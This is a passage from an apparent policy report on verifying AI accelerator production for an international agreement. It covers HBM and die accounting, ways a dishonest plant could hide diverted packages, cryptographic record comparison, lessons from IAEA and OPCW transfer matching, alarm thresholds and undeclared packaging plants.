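In the running example, an honest plant starts 22,400 packages. If each package takes eight HBM stacks, the plant uses 179,200 stacks. In the dishonest version, the official line starts 21,952 packages, which use 175,616 stacks, and the 448 hidden packages use another 3,584. The total is the same, so the plant's HBM orders would look normal. Inspectors would detect the diversion only by comparing the 179,200 stacks delivered with the 175,616 needed for the packages in the books, a difference of 3,584 stacks, or 2% of the deliveries.

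This assumes that the managers take the HBM stacks from the plant's own supply. If they get them elsewhere, the plant's HBM ledger will balance and the gap will appear in another buyer's ledger, unless the stacks come from an undeclared stockpile. In that case no ledger will have a gap, so the opening declaration has to cover HBM as well as dies.

Ordinary variations at a working plant could easily hide a 2% gap. Suppose the plant processes the 1,000 wafers in a month and keeps six weeks' supply of HBM, or 268,800 stacks. Miscounting that stock by 1.3% would produce an error as large as the whole gap. The plant also uses about 6,000 stacks a day, so recording one day's deliveries in the wrong month would create an error larger than the number of stacks the managers need.

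Failed packages cause a similar problem, because the HBM in them is usually lost. Epoch AI gives a yield of 95% to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS. The dishonest plant ships 20,854 good packages, so it would have started about 21,065 at a 99% yield and 21,952 at 95%. The difference is roughly 7,100 HBM stacks, twice as many as the hidden packages need. Inspectors who estimated the failures from a typical yield would miss the diversion. They would have to count the failed packages and any stacks that broke before assembly, just as they count rejected dies.

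The plant may also use the same type of stack in other designers' products, which adds more uncertainty. If those products take another 500,000 stacks a month, a 1% error in the figure for their use is 5,000 stacks. Balancing the HBM for the whole plant would be safer than balancing it for one customer at a time, because managers could otherwise record the missing stacks as used in another customer's product.

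Substrates avoid this last difficulty because each package needs one, and a substrate designed for one accelerator won't normally fit another. The 448 hidden packages therefore need 448 extra substrates of the same design. The managers could have them made elsewhere under a different part number, but they would then need another supplier's help. Interposers are less useful as a check because TSMC makes many of its own.

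American export law already contains a check of this kind. *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in December 2024, lets exporters send certain HBM directly to packaging sites in China and other restricted destinations. If a site's owners are based in the United States or certain trusted countries, the site only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the chip's designer. Any other site has to return the finished packages to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many HBM units as it sent. A discrepancy above 1% is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before passing on the packages or sending more HBM to that site or designer. If it can't, it has to report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

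The hidden packages in the example would exceed the 1% limit. But 1% of 179,200 is 1,792 stacks, so a more cautious plant could hide 224 packages for every 1,000 wafers without exceeding it. The rule also compares the HBM sent with the HBM in finished packages, with no separate allowance for failures. With a 5% failure rate, an honest site would exceed the limit every time unless it could return the failed packages and have them counted too. If exporters got used to attributing flagged shortfalls to ordinary failures, a dishonest site could give the same explanation. An inspectorate would do better to require sites to return every failed package and set the limit close to zero.

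Firms' records can match perfectly and still not reveal smuggling. In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported on a technique for getting HBM past US controls. According to a summary in Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, a smuggler's own design firm makes cheap processors too slow to need a licence, packages them with HBM and exports them legally. The records would match because every HBM stack is in a declared product. To detect the scheme, an inspectorate would have to ask why a cheap processor needed such expensive memory.

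Inspectors could also make the comparison worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI accelerators used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only 10% of its most advanced wafers. HBM and CoWoS are therefore better indicators than wafers. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers' use did not account for 36% of the HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion. This gap fits reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling HBM before new US controls took effect. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

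Even rough estimates from public data can detect a very large flow, but not a small one. The HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025. At perhaps $3,000 of memory per accelerator, 1% of that would supply more than 100,000 accelerators. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when it assumes each part was used. An inspectorate could do much better with delivery lists from the memory makers. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of HBM wafer production, so three lists would cover nearly all of it.

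### Whether the record keepers are independent

A second record helps only if whoever keeps it would not falsify it to match the first. Let p be the probability that a foundry falsifies a shipping record, and q the probability that the packaging firm then falsifies its own record to match. The probability that the foundry falsifies its record and the comparison fails to catch it is p × q.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that one firm falsifies its records. If the second firm has nothing to do with the first, the chance that it falsifies its own records to match might also be about 5%, so the chance that both do is 0.25%, or one in 400. If one owner gives orders to both firms, the second probability is close to 100% and the chance that both falsify is about 5%, which is no better than having a single record. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the second probability in practice.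 Inspectors would have to judge it from who owns the firms, who pays them and which government they answer to.

A foundry in Taiwan and an unrelated packaging firm in Malaysia would be a fairly good pair for checking records. They have different owners and probably different auditors, and each shipment between them passes through two customs offices. Their interests also conflict. If a box arrives one wafer short, the packaging firm will want to report it at once to avoid being blamed. However, the chip designer may be paying both firms, and a large designer could ask the foundry to leave a box off its list and the packaging firm to process it without reporting it. Inspectors should therefore look for a third record that the designer doesn't pay for, such as the customs entries.

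TSMC, Samsung and Intel each make wafers and package dies, so for much of their output one firm keeps the records of both steps. TSMC's dominance of both steps removes the most useful comparison, between the fab's records and the packaging plant's, because a senior manager could order changes to both on the same day. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, count this dominance as an advantage.

The three firms differ in how many outside records remain. TSMC buys or receives its HBM from other companies, and its customers count the accelerators they get. If TSMC wanted to hide 448 packages, it would have to explain the missing HBM to a memory maker or a customer. Samsung makes HBM, so it could in principle supply the wafers, memory and packaging for an accelerator itself. Intel has to buy HBM, but it designs many of the processors it makes, so no outside designer keeps a separate count of those.

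Cross-checking is hardest when both firms are in one country and influenced by its state. The firms may have separate managers and compete for customers, but their government can instruct both. It can also instruct the customs office and probably the auditors, so five matching records might be no better evidence than one. Foreign suppliers' records would be the best outside evidence. If the country has to import its HBM, the amount on the exporter's delivery list limits how many accelerators it can package. That limit would no longer apply if the country made enough HBM of its own. AI Frontiers describes Chinese memory makers such as CXMT as still racing to catch up. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes HBM production as hard to copy in secret, but also notes that China has an emerging supply chain for AI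 chips.

### What can replace a missing second record

When nobody else keeps an independent record, the inspectorate has to make one. It can read wafer IDs at the fab gate, photograph the reject film and count failed packages. At a TSMC plant, this might be needed only at the handoff from the fab to the packaging line, since outside firms have records of the HBM going in and the accelerators coming out. In a country where the government controls every firm, inspectors would need their own count at each handoff, which would be far more expensive and intrusive.

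Staff could also reveal false records. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, including those about chip production. Falsifying a record usually takes the cooperation of several people, any of whom might report it. This approach is less promising under a government that punishes whistleblowers, although offering employees and their families protection abroad might help.

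Inspectors can also ask for the data a plant uses to run its machines, in addition to the reports it prepares for them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) makes a similar argument about the databases in which the United States and Russia track their warheads. Both countries have good reasons to keep these databases accurate, because an error could mean losing a warhead, and maintaining a second, false database would be risky. A packaging plant also needs accurate wafer maps, or its machines will pick up dead dies. But the argument is weaker for a small diversion. The managers in the running example need only 896 false entries among 64,000, and the line would still run well with them.

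Harack and colleagues conclude that every verification tool is imperfect and that inspectors should combine tools with different weaknesses. For chip records, that means choosing additional evidence according to who could falsify it. If inspectors already have the foundry's shipping list, a memory maker's delivery list adds a good deal of protection against falsification by the foundry's managers, while the foundry's own invoices add little.

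### Comparing lists without handing them over

Firms will resist showing anyone records that reveal their yields and their customers' orders. *OreProof* (Hrabar, Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in mining, where companies least want to disclose their suppliers, yields and prices, which would help to prove where gold came from.

Suppose a foundry ships six dies, numbered 1 to 6. The packaging firm's records list dies 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and also a die 9 that the foundry did not ship. Inspectors want to learn that die 4 is missing and die 9 is unexplained, preferably without seeing the rest of the records.

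Each firm could send the inspectorate hashes of its die IDs instead of the IDs themselves. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. If two firms each listed six IDs and had five in common, five hashes would match and each list would have one left over.

Plain hashes would not keep the IDs secret, because die IDs are easy to guess. The format used earlier, as in A731-08-03-06, allows 26,000 lot numbers, with 25 wafers per lot and 64 dies per wafer, or 41.6 million IDs in all. A laptop could hash them all within minutes and look up the matches. The two firms can prevent this by adding the same secret key to each ID before hashing it and keeping the key from the inspectorate. The inspectorate would still see the length of each list and how many dies matched. If the firms reused the key,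 the inspectorate could also follow a die from one report to the next.

Hashes can also stop a firm from changing its account later. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that North Korea could commit to a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations and reveal them one at a time. It would hash each entry with a random number, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one code was left. Publishing that code would commit the country to the whole list. To reveal one entry later, it would show the entry and a few of the intermediate codes, without exposing the other entries.

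The design gives every point on a map grid its own place in the list, so the country must commit to either a site or nothing at each of about 151,000 points. A packaging firm could do the same for every die site on every wafer, and would then have to commit to an outcome for all 64,000 dies in the example rather than leave some out. Revealing one die's outcome would take only 16 intermediate codes, and the published code would not disclose the plant's yield.

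Inspectors would then choose which entries to open. For missile silos, UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests using public random numbers to make such choices, so that neither side can rig the selection. Opening 213 of the 64,000 entries would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 896 false ones. Inspectors would recognise a false entry only if they went to the reject store and examined the die.

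A more advanced method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a firm prove a statement about data without revealing the data. Perry proposes using it to show that every change in a warhead's record obeys a treaty's rules. In a prototype for tracing gold, Hrabar and colleagues use it to prove that a batch came from an approved source or met a minimum purity. In their tests, an outsider could infer three of four types of confidential information from an ordinary transparent ledger and none from the prototype. A packaging firm could prove that its packages, rejects and stock added up to the dies it had received, and record the proof on a shared ledger like the one in SEMI's T26. But the dishonest managers could also produce a valid proof, because their false books add up to 64,000 too.

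**Private set intersection** (PSI) lets two parties find the items on both their lists without revealing the rest. In one common version, each firm converts its die IDs to numbers and scrambles them with its own secret key. The firms exchange the results, and each scrambles the other's numbers again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a die on both lists ends up as the same number.

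A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose die 1 converts to the number 2. The foundry's secret is to raise numbers to the power 3, and the packaging firm's is to raise them to the power 5:

- The foundry goes first: 2³ = 8, and 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 16.
- The packaging firm goes first: 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 9, and 9³ leaves a remainder of 16.

Both routes give 16, so the firms know this die is in both their records. If another die converts to 3, it ends up as 12, which doesn't match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secrets.

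In the example, the foundry would learn that dies 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 were on the packaging firm's list and that die 4 was not. It would not learn about die 9. The inspectorate would learn nothing unless the firms reported the result, so it should receive the result directly. *PEPSI* (2023) describes a shortcut for large lists, in which the parties sort items into groups and search only the relevant group, but notes that this reveals which group an item belongs to. With die IDs, the group might be a lot number, which could identify the customer.

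The shortcut is probably unnecessary here. *Efficient Batched Oblivious PRF with Applications to Private Set Intersection* reports comparing two lists of about a million items each in 4.3 seconds, and a million dies would be about 15,600 wafers in the running example. But that protocol assumes both parties follow its steps honestly, and PSI in general doesn't verify that a firm has the dies on its list. If the packaging firm knew the ID of the missing die 4 from the shipping documents, it could add that ID to its list. Inspectors would need both firms to commit to their lists beforehand and would then have to ask to see some of the dies.

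A counting version of PSI reveals how many items match, but not which ones. *Mistakes of A Popular Protocol Calculating Private Set Intersection and Union Cardinality* (2022) explains that each party also learns an upper limit on the size of the other's list. The paper corrects errors in a widely used protocol, which is a good reason to have outside experts check any system before an agreement relies on it.

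The simplest method is for both firms to give their full lists to a trusted third-party auditor, who reports only the differences. The auditor can follow up a discrepancy immediately, but also sees every customer's volumes and could leak them or be hacked. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that all sides have inspected and that can run computations on private data. A much smaller version, perhaps a single computer in a sealed room, could compare the lists and then erase them.

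| Method | What inspectors learn in the example | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes with a shared key | Five dies match and one on each list does not | The length of both lists; all the IDs, if someone leaks the key |
| PSI | Dies 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 match, if they receive the result | To each firm, which of its own dies are on the other's list |
| Counting version of PSI | Five dies match | An upper limit on the length of each list |
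| Trusted third party | Die 4 is missing and die 9 is unexplained | Everything, but only to the third party |

The best method depends on what the two firms already know. A foundry and its packaging firm both know which wafers were in a shipment, so they have little to hide from each other, and hashes sent to the inspectorate would probably be enough. PSI would be more useful between rival packaging firms. A die can't be in two packages, so their lists should never overlap. If they don't, neither firm learns much more than the approximate size of the other's list. An overlap would suggest that somebody had copied a legitimate die's ID onto a stolen die.

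## Explaining a mismatch between sender and receiver

When a foundry's shipping list doesn't match a packaging firm's receipts, the most likely explanation is a mistake. Two international inspectorates have long compared senders' reports with receivers', and both find mismatches so often that diversion can't plausibly explain most of them. Their experience suggests which mistakes a chip inspectorate should expect, and that a backlog of innocent mismatches could hide a real loss.

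### How two-sided accounting has worked elsewhere

The IAEA collects reports from both the sender and the receiver of nuclear material and tries to pair them, a process it calls transit matching. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of domestic and foreign transfers at about 500,000 a year. The agency's software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers automatically, but only about 25% of the foreign ones. Staff had to deal with the rest by hand.

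Two reports can fail to match even when nothing is missing, because the sender and receiver may have described the same drum of nuclear material differently. Practices vary more between countries than within one, where a single authority oversees both plants and can impose one set of codes. The nuclear-weapon states report some transfers voluntarily, so a sender may report a transfer that the receiver leaves out. At a 2016 workshop, officials worked through hypothetical cases such as an export addressed to a decommissioned plant, and a ship that turned back with mechanical trouble after its government had reported the export.

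Every quarter the IAEA sends governments a list of unmatched imports, and every six months a statement of open cases. Gilligan and colleagues urge governments not to let cases stay open for "months, years, or even decades". They conclude that inaccurate reports delay matching more than late ones. They mainly advise receivers to follow the IAEA's rule of recording the sender's figures first, and to use the sender's batch name as well. They also recommend a permanent contact address in each country, software that catches errors before a report is sent, and publishing the number of unmatched transfers by country.

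*Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015) proposes linking the number on each container to the batch inside it. A chip inspectorate could do the same by recording each box's seal number with the IDs of the wafers inside. An exporting government can also check whether its goods arrived by matching the sender's and receiver's records. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* describes how the United States relies on such matching to confirm that nuclear material sold for peaceful use reached the buyer.

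The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, has more trouble explaining mismatches. Schedules 2 and 3 of the treaty list chemicals that could help make weapons but also have civilian uses. Each year, governments declare how much of these chemicals they exported to, and imported from, each other country. The OPCW records a discrepancy when the exporting and importing governments' totals for a chemical differ by more than a set amount, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3.

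In 2023, 807 transfers of these chemicals were large enough to require a declaration, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies, according to the OPCW (2025). The share was similar in earlier years, at 66% for 2017 in the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) and 71% for 2019 in the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). Figures in later OPCW annual reports (2022, 2024) work out to 74% for 2020 and 71% for 2022.

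The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the causes of these mismatches but doesn't give the share due to each. Drafting errors are among the most frequent. People enter litres for kilograms or kilograms for tonnes, and "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Officials also confuse one chemical with another, or count the whole weight of a mixture when only part of it is a scheduled chemical. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years.

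Other discrepancies come from different national rules. The UK government declares Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any quantity, while some countries ignore small shipments. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter counts mixtures containing more than 10% of a chemical and the importer counts only those above 30%, so the exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer 21. Exporters may name a country that the goods only passed through, and a government may not know what enters its free ports. A government can also use the reply form to report that it checked its data and found no error.

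The OPCW has tried several remedies. In 2017 it added a section to its database for recording the causes that governments report. It also gave each discrepancy its own reference key, so that two governments could discuss a case without mentioning classified details. It worked with the World Customs Organization to give the 33 most traded chemicals their own customs codes. In November 2024, national officials were still exchanging advice on discrepancies at their annual meeting, according to another OPCW (2025) document. The share for 2023 was no lower than for 2017, but these figures come from the declarations as filed, so they may include cases that governments later explained.

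The OPCW has better results with Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents. Governments notify it of each transfer of these chemicals. According to the OPCW, both sides notified and declared 28 of 29 transfers in 2023, but only 15 of 19 in 2020. The numbers are small, and they show only whether both sides made a declaration, not whether the quantities agreed. Still, they suggest that a chip inspectorate should ask for reports on individual shipments, because it cannot tell from an annual total which shipment caused a difference.

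### Which causes carry over to dies

Most of the clerical causes of mismatches would also arise with dies. A foundry may report in wafers while the packaging firm reports in dies, and a box that leaves on the last day of a month may arrive in the next. Shipments through a trading hub could appear under the wrong country. Governments might also disagree about which designs the agreement covers, so one might declare a shipment that the other doesn't.

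Inspectors can count dies, so the causes of mismatch that come from measuring bulk material mostly don't apply. A firm can't blame a shortage on an imprecise scale or a different concentration limit.

Die IDs help even more, because a typing error and a theft can produce the same shortfall in the totals. If both firms record IDs, inspectors can see when the same dies are on both lists under different dates or product codes. They can also catch a swap that leaves the totals unchanged. But for a tray of loose dies labeled only with a count, inspectors still have to compare totals.

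IDs also introduce errors. Two firms may write the same die as A731-08-03-06 and A731-8-3-6, or count rows from opposite edges of the wafer. Matching software would then report dies as missing from one list and unexplained on the other. Such errors usually affect whole wafers in a regular pattern, so they are easy to recognise, but they could overwhelm the inspectorate in its first months. The IAEA's 25% rate for foreign transfers is a good reason to agree on one format and test it on real shipments before relying on it.

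### The order of investigation

Suppose a foundry reports shipping 1,000 wafers in March, which is 64,000 dies, and the packaging firm reports receiving 62,158, a difference of 1,842 dies. Before asking for explanations, inspectors should copy both firms' logs and camera recordings, because someone could alter the logs, and cameras often record over old footage. They can then start with easy checks for common mistakes before moving on to searches and interviews, which disrupt a plant and imply suspicion.

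1. **Dates and goods in transit.** One box of 25 wafers left on 31 March and arrived on 2 April, which explains 1,600 dies. Inspectors can close this step when they have seen the box, checked its seal and read the wafer IDs. A dispatch note alone is not enough, since the thieves in Oakland also collected their load on schedule. This should take a day or two once the box is due.
2. **Units and product codes.** The packaging firm booked another box under a similar design with 62 die sites per wafer instead of 64, which explains 50 more. The wafer IDs and the declared layout settle the matter within a day.
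3. **Counting errors.** The remaining 192 dies are equivalent to three wafers. Someone who hasn't seen either firm's figure recounts the boxes with an inspector present, and finds 25 wafers in a box recorded as holding 24. Allow two days.
4. **Losses in process.** A wafer broke during unpacking, and staff put the pieces in the scrap store without recording them. Inspectors should ask for the fragments, which should weigh about 128 grams in all and include the piece with the scribed ID. A written statement that a wafer broke should not close the case. Allow three days.
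5. **The physical stock.** One wafer, or 64 dies, is still missing. Inspectors search for its ID at both plants, including among wafers of other designs, because it may have gone into the wrong box or never left the foundry. Only the wafer itself closes this step. Allow a week.
6. **The people.** If the search fails, inspectors interview the packers, the carrier's staff and the receiving clerks separately, and compare their accounts with door logs and the recordings copied at the start. Interviews may reveal where the wafer went, but consistent accounts don't prove that it was lost innocently. Allow another week.

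At each step, the explanation has to account for an exact number of dies and, where possible, particular IDs. In this example, inspectors who accepted "a late box and some clerical errors" would have missed the last wafer.

Inspectors also need to avoid treating every warning as a theft. In the IAEA's system, a suspicious seal or camera recording does not by itself show that someone removed material, so inspectors check the material. Likewise, if the seal on a box of wafers is broken, inspectors should count the wafers. If all the right wafers are inside, they still need to know who opened the box, but they aren't looking for missing dies.

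### How much time there is

The whole investigation takes about three weeks. Whether that is fast enough depends on what is missing. A thief with a hidden packaging line and HBM and substrates ready might turn a stolen wafer into working accelerators in about two months. Starting from tested dies might take a month, and finished packages could be running in a server within a week or two. These estimates are rough. A thief who still had to find a packaging plant would need much longer.

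The time available to act starts running at the theft, not when inspectors notice the mismatch. If firms report transfers within a few days, a three-week investigation into a missing wafer leaves roughly a month to act. If they report monthly, as under IAEA rules, most of that month could pass before the investigation starts. For missing packages, inspectors don't have time to go through the steps in order. Some should start searching the stock and interviewing people on the first day, while others check the paperwork.

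The IAEA sets its deadlines in a similar way. It aims to detect within a month the loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which would take longer to turn into a weapon. By contrast, the OPCW says its governing council gave governments 90 days to answer requests to clarify their declarations, a period in which a stolen wafer could be put to use.

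Inspectors could gain time by matching the records before the plant does anything it can't reverse. The IAEA has a system at some nuclear plants that compares the operator's declarations with readings from the agency's own equipment and notifies the operator when they match. The operator can then take a step such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut. At a packaging plant, the equivalent step is dicing. The plant would keep each box of wafers intact until the foundry's list and its own receipt agreed. If the inspectorate answered promptly, the delay of a day or two would matter little in a process that takes months.

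If a mismatch is still unexplained after three weeks, the inspectorate should record the wafer as missing and leave the case open. If the foundry had already assigned IDs to the dies, inspectors can look for those IDs whenever they check finished chips.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

A difference of one wafer in a sealed box should prompt an investigation, because wafers have IDs and 25 of them are easy to count. A difference in the monthly balance of a busy packaging plant is harder to judge, because any count of thousands of unfinished lots is likely to contain errors. Inspectors would not have time to investigate every difference.

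Suppose that honest plants' unaccounted differences average zero, with a standard deviation of 40 dies, and that the inspectorate checks 50 balance areas every month, or 600 balances a year. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Alarm when more than this many dies are missing | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a single theft of 60 dies | Chance of catching a single theft of 120 dies |
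|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95 | 69% | 98% |
| 80 | 14 | 31% | 84% |
| 120 | 1 | 7% | 50% |

Inspectors would start almost two pointless investigations a week at the lowest threshold, and would probably begin to accept the first plausible excuse. The highest threshold would leave them time to investigate every alarm properly, but they would usually miss a theft of 60 dies.

Better counting helps more than any choice of threshold. If plants reduced the standard deviation from 40 dies to 10, a threshold of 30 would still produce about one false alarm a year and would catch more than 99% of thefts of 60 dies.

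Shipments need their own threshold. If the inspectorate simply added sender–receiver differences to the plant's monthly balance, a missing wafer of 64 dies would not trigger an alarm set at 80. A worked example from the OPCW shows how a high threshold can end an inquiry early. An exporter declares 55 tonnes of a chemical and the importer declares 20. The exporter then finds that 20 of its tonnes were another chemical, which reduces the difference from 35 tonnes to 15. That is below the 30-tonne limit, so it no longer counts as a discrepancy, although nobody has explained it. This may be sensible for an industrial chemical that countries trade by the thousand tonnes, but an inspectorate for AI chips should keep the unexplained remainder on record.

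A plant's managers will learn roughly how large a difference triggers an investigation and can stay below it. Inspectors should therefore also investigate a few smaller differences each year, chosen at random.

### Adding up small differences

A patient thief can take a few dies at a time. Suppose managers remove 20 dies a month from a plant where the alarm is set at 120, and each month's count of the closing stock is slightly wrong. In the table, a positive error means the inspectors counted too many dies, and a positive difference means dies appear to be missing.

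| Month | Dies taken | Error in closing count | Unaccounted difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | +15 | 5 | 5 |
| February | 20 | −30 | 65 | 70 |
| March | 20 | +20 | −30 | 40 |
| April | 20 | −10 | 50 | 90 |
| May | 20 | +25 | −15 | 75 |
| June | 20 | −5 | 50 | 125 |

By June the running total is 125, very close to the 120 dies the managers have taken. But no single month comes close to the threshold, and in March and May the plant seems to have extra dies.

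The running total is so accurate because most counting errors cancel. January's closing stock is also February's opening stock, so counting 15 dies too many at the end of January makes January's difference 15 too low and February's 15 too high. After six months, only the errors in the first and last counts remain. Errors in recording receipts and shipments don't cancel this way. If they were independent and had a standard deviation of 40 dies a month, their total after a year would have a standard deviation of 40 × √12, or about 139 dies. Inspectors should therefore match shipments by ID before relying on the running total.

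A simple total can still mislead if it starts with a surplus. If a plant's books were 200 dies in surplus at the start of the year, its managers could take 320 before the total passed 120. A standard statistical method called CUSUM avoids this:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

Here dₜ is the month's unaccounted difference, and k is a small allowance, usually half the monthly loss that inspectors most want to detect. The total S never falls below zero, so an old surplus can't offset a new loss. The inspectorate would need to set the alarm level for S separately, by testing it on records from honest plants. It should also investigate large surpluses, since unrecorded dies are the easiest to remove later.

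Inspectors should also keep a running total of the losses they have already explained. A broken wafer with all its fragments is a convincing explanation for one loss, but becomes less convincing when breakages recur. If ten wafers a year are reported broken on one route and only one a year on similar routes, inspectors should check whether the fragments came from the wafers on the list, even though they closed each case at the time.

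## Undeclared wafers and undeclared packaging plants

If no declared plant recorded a wafer, there will be no mismatch in the records for inspectors to investigate, and even a running total kept for years will not include the wafer.

| Does a fab record the wafer leaving? | Does a packaging plant record it arriving? | What inspectors learn from matching | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
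| Yes | Yes | The records agree | The wafer arrived, or the plant signed for a wafer it never received |
| Yes | No | A wafer is missing | A late box, a clerical mistake or a diversion |
| No | Yes | A wafer has no known origin | A clerical mistake, a fab that under-reports, or a fab outside the agreement |
| No | No | Nothing | The wafer doesn't exist, or somebody has kept it out of every declared plant's records |

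If neither the fab nor the packaging plant has a record of a wafer, inspectors see the same thing they would see if the wafer had never been made. Better matching software can't find the wafer, because there are no records to match.

A secret fab is the least likely source of an undeclared wafer. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because a suitable fab would be too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to remain true for some years. It would be easier to hide a stock of wafers before the opening declaration, or to take a box of them out of a declared fab through a door that inspectors weren't watching. A fab could also ship AI wafers under the name of an exempt design.

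All these wafers still need packaging, as do stolen wafers and good dies written off as rejects. A declared packaging plant could do the work on an unrecorded night shift, but inspectors could catch it with a surprise count of its parts and rejects. To avoid inspectors altogether, the diverter needs an undeclared packaging plant.

### How big a hidden plant would have to be

The size of the plant depends on how many chips it must supply. The table below uses the two-die package from the earlier example, with eight HBM stacks, and counts each logic die as one H100. It assumes that 70% of dies are good, that about 15 of these large packages fit on one interposer wafer, and that no packages fail.

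| Size of cluster, in H100s | Packages | Logic wafers | Interposer wafers | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | About 220 | About 330 | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | About 2,200 | About 3,300 | 400,000 |

TSMC and its partners may soon be able to process nearly 200,000 interposer wafers a month. Packaging the chips for even the largest cluster in the table would take less than 2% of one month's capacity, so a hidden plant could be tiny by industry standards.

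An undeclared packaging plant wouldn't need many machines either. The 5,000 packages for the middle cluster contain 50,000 logic dies and HBM stacks in total. If a slow bonder took a minute to place each one, a single machine running day and night would finish in about five weeks. The rest of the line might take longer, but this shows why counting the world's large packaging plants can't rule out a small one.

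### Equipment, materials, skills and floor space

According to *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush*, by the Substack writer leonliao, advanced packaging uses machines for polishing, thinning, dicing, electroplating, cleaning, bonding, moulding, inspection and testing. None of these machines is as hard to obtain as the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading fabs use, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a logic die, so a hidden plant could order interposers from an older fab instead of making them.

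The materials include temporary adhesives that hold a thinned wafer to a carrier, underfill that protects the solder joints, moulding compound, and pastes or sheets that carry heat away. leonliao considers the long qualification process the hardest part of supplying them, since an expensive chip has to survive years of heat and mechanical stress. A hidden plant could skip much of this testing if its owner accepted some accelerators failing early.

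Skilled staff would probably be harder to find. Large packages warp as they heat and cool, and keeping the joints intact takes experience. The history of SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging firm, gives some idea of how long this takes to learn. SMIC, China's leading foundry, and JCET, the country's largest packaging firm, founded it in 2014. It tuned its first processes within a year and was bumping wafers for Qualcomm by 2016, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). Packages that combine several dies came later, growing from 5.3% of its revenue in 2022 to more than 56% by mid-2025, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026).

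SJ Semiconductor had two experienced parent companies and plenty of money. A group starting from nothing would need longer, but a government could move a team of engineers from a declared plant to a hidden one.

No published figures seem to exist for the floor space or staff of a small advanced packaging line. As a rough guess, a line of 30 machines, at 15 square metres each, would need 450 square metres of clean room, a little more than a basketball court, plus space for storage and air handling. All of this could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

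An undeclared packaging plant would be hard to find from the air. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A small packaging line would draw far less power and look like any other light industrial site. Inspectors might therefore find a data centre before the plant that supplied it.

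Poor yield would make the plant easier to notice because it would need more parts. Epoch AI notes that a packaging failure costs more as packages grow, since each one contains more logic and memory. Commercial firms can't afford many failures, but a government that badly wanted 5,000 accelerators might accept a yield of 50%. It would then need 80,000 HBM stacks instead of 40,000, and twice as many good dies.

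### Simpler packages

A diverter who can't get HBM, or can't join it to a logic die, might settle for a weaker chip. Huawei already sells one, the Ascend 950PR, which was in mass production by early 2026. Epoch AI concludes that it probably uses a memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones. This memory doesn't need the thousands of very short, dense connections that HBM does. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as Huawei's earlier 910C, but can move data to and from that memory only half as fast.

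The slower memory matters less for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes a user's prompt, than for generating the answer, because prefill depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill for this reason. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, and for serving models on a large scale. But customers evidently have uses for the 950PR, since Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, half of Epoch AI's estimate for all Huawei AI chips that year.

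Simpler packaging would be little help to someone who had stolen dies designed for HBM. An H100 die, for example, has circuits that communicate only with HBM, and nobody can change them after the wafer leaves the fab. The danger comes from dies that can be packaged with or without HBM. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR and the faster 950DT, which uses HBM, share the same compute die. An agreement that identified AI dies by their HBM interface could miss a die like this, so identifying them by their matrix circuits would be safer.

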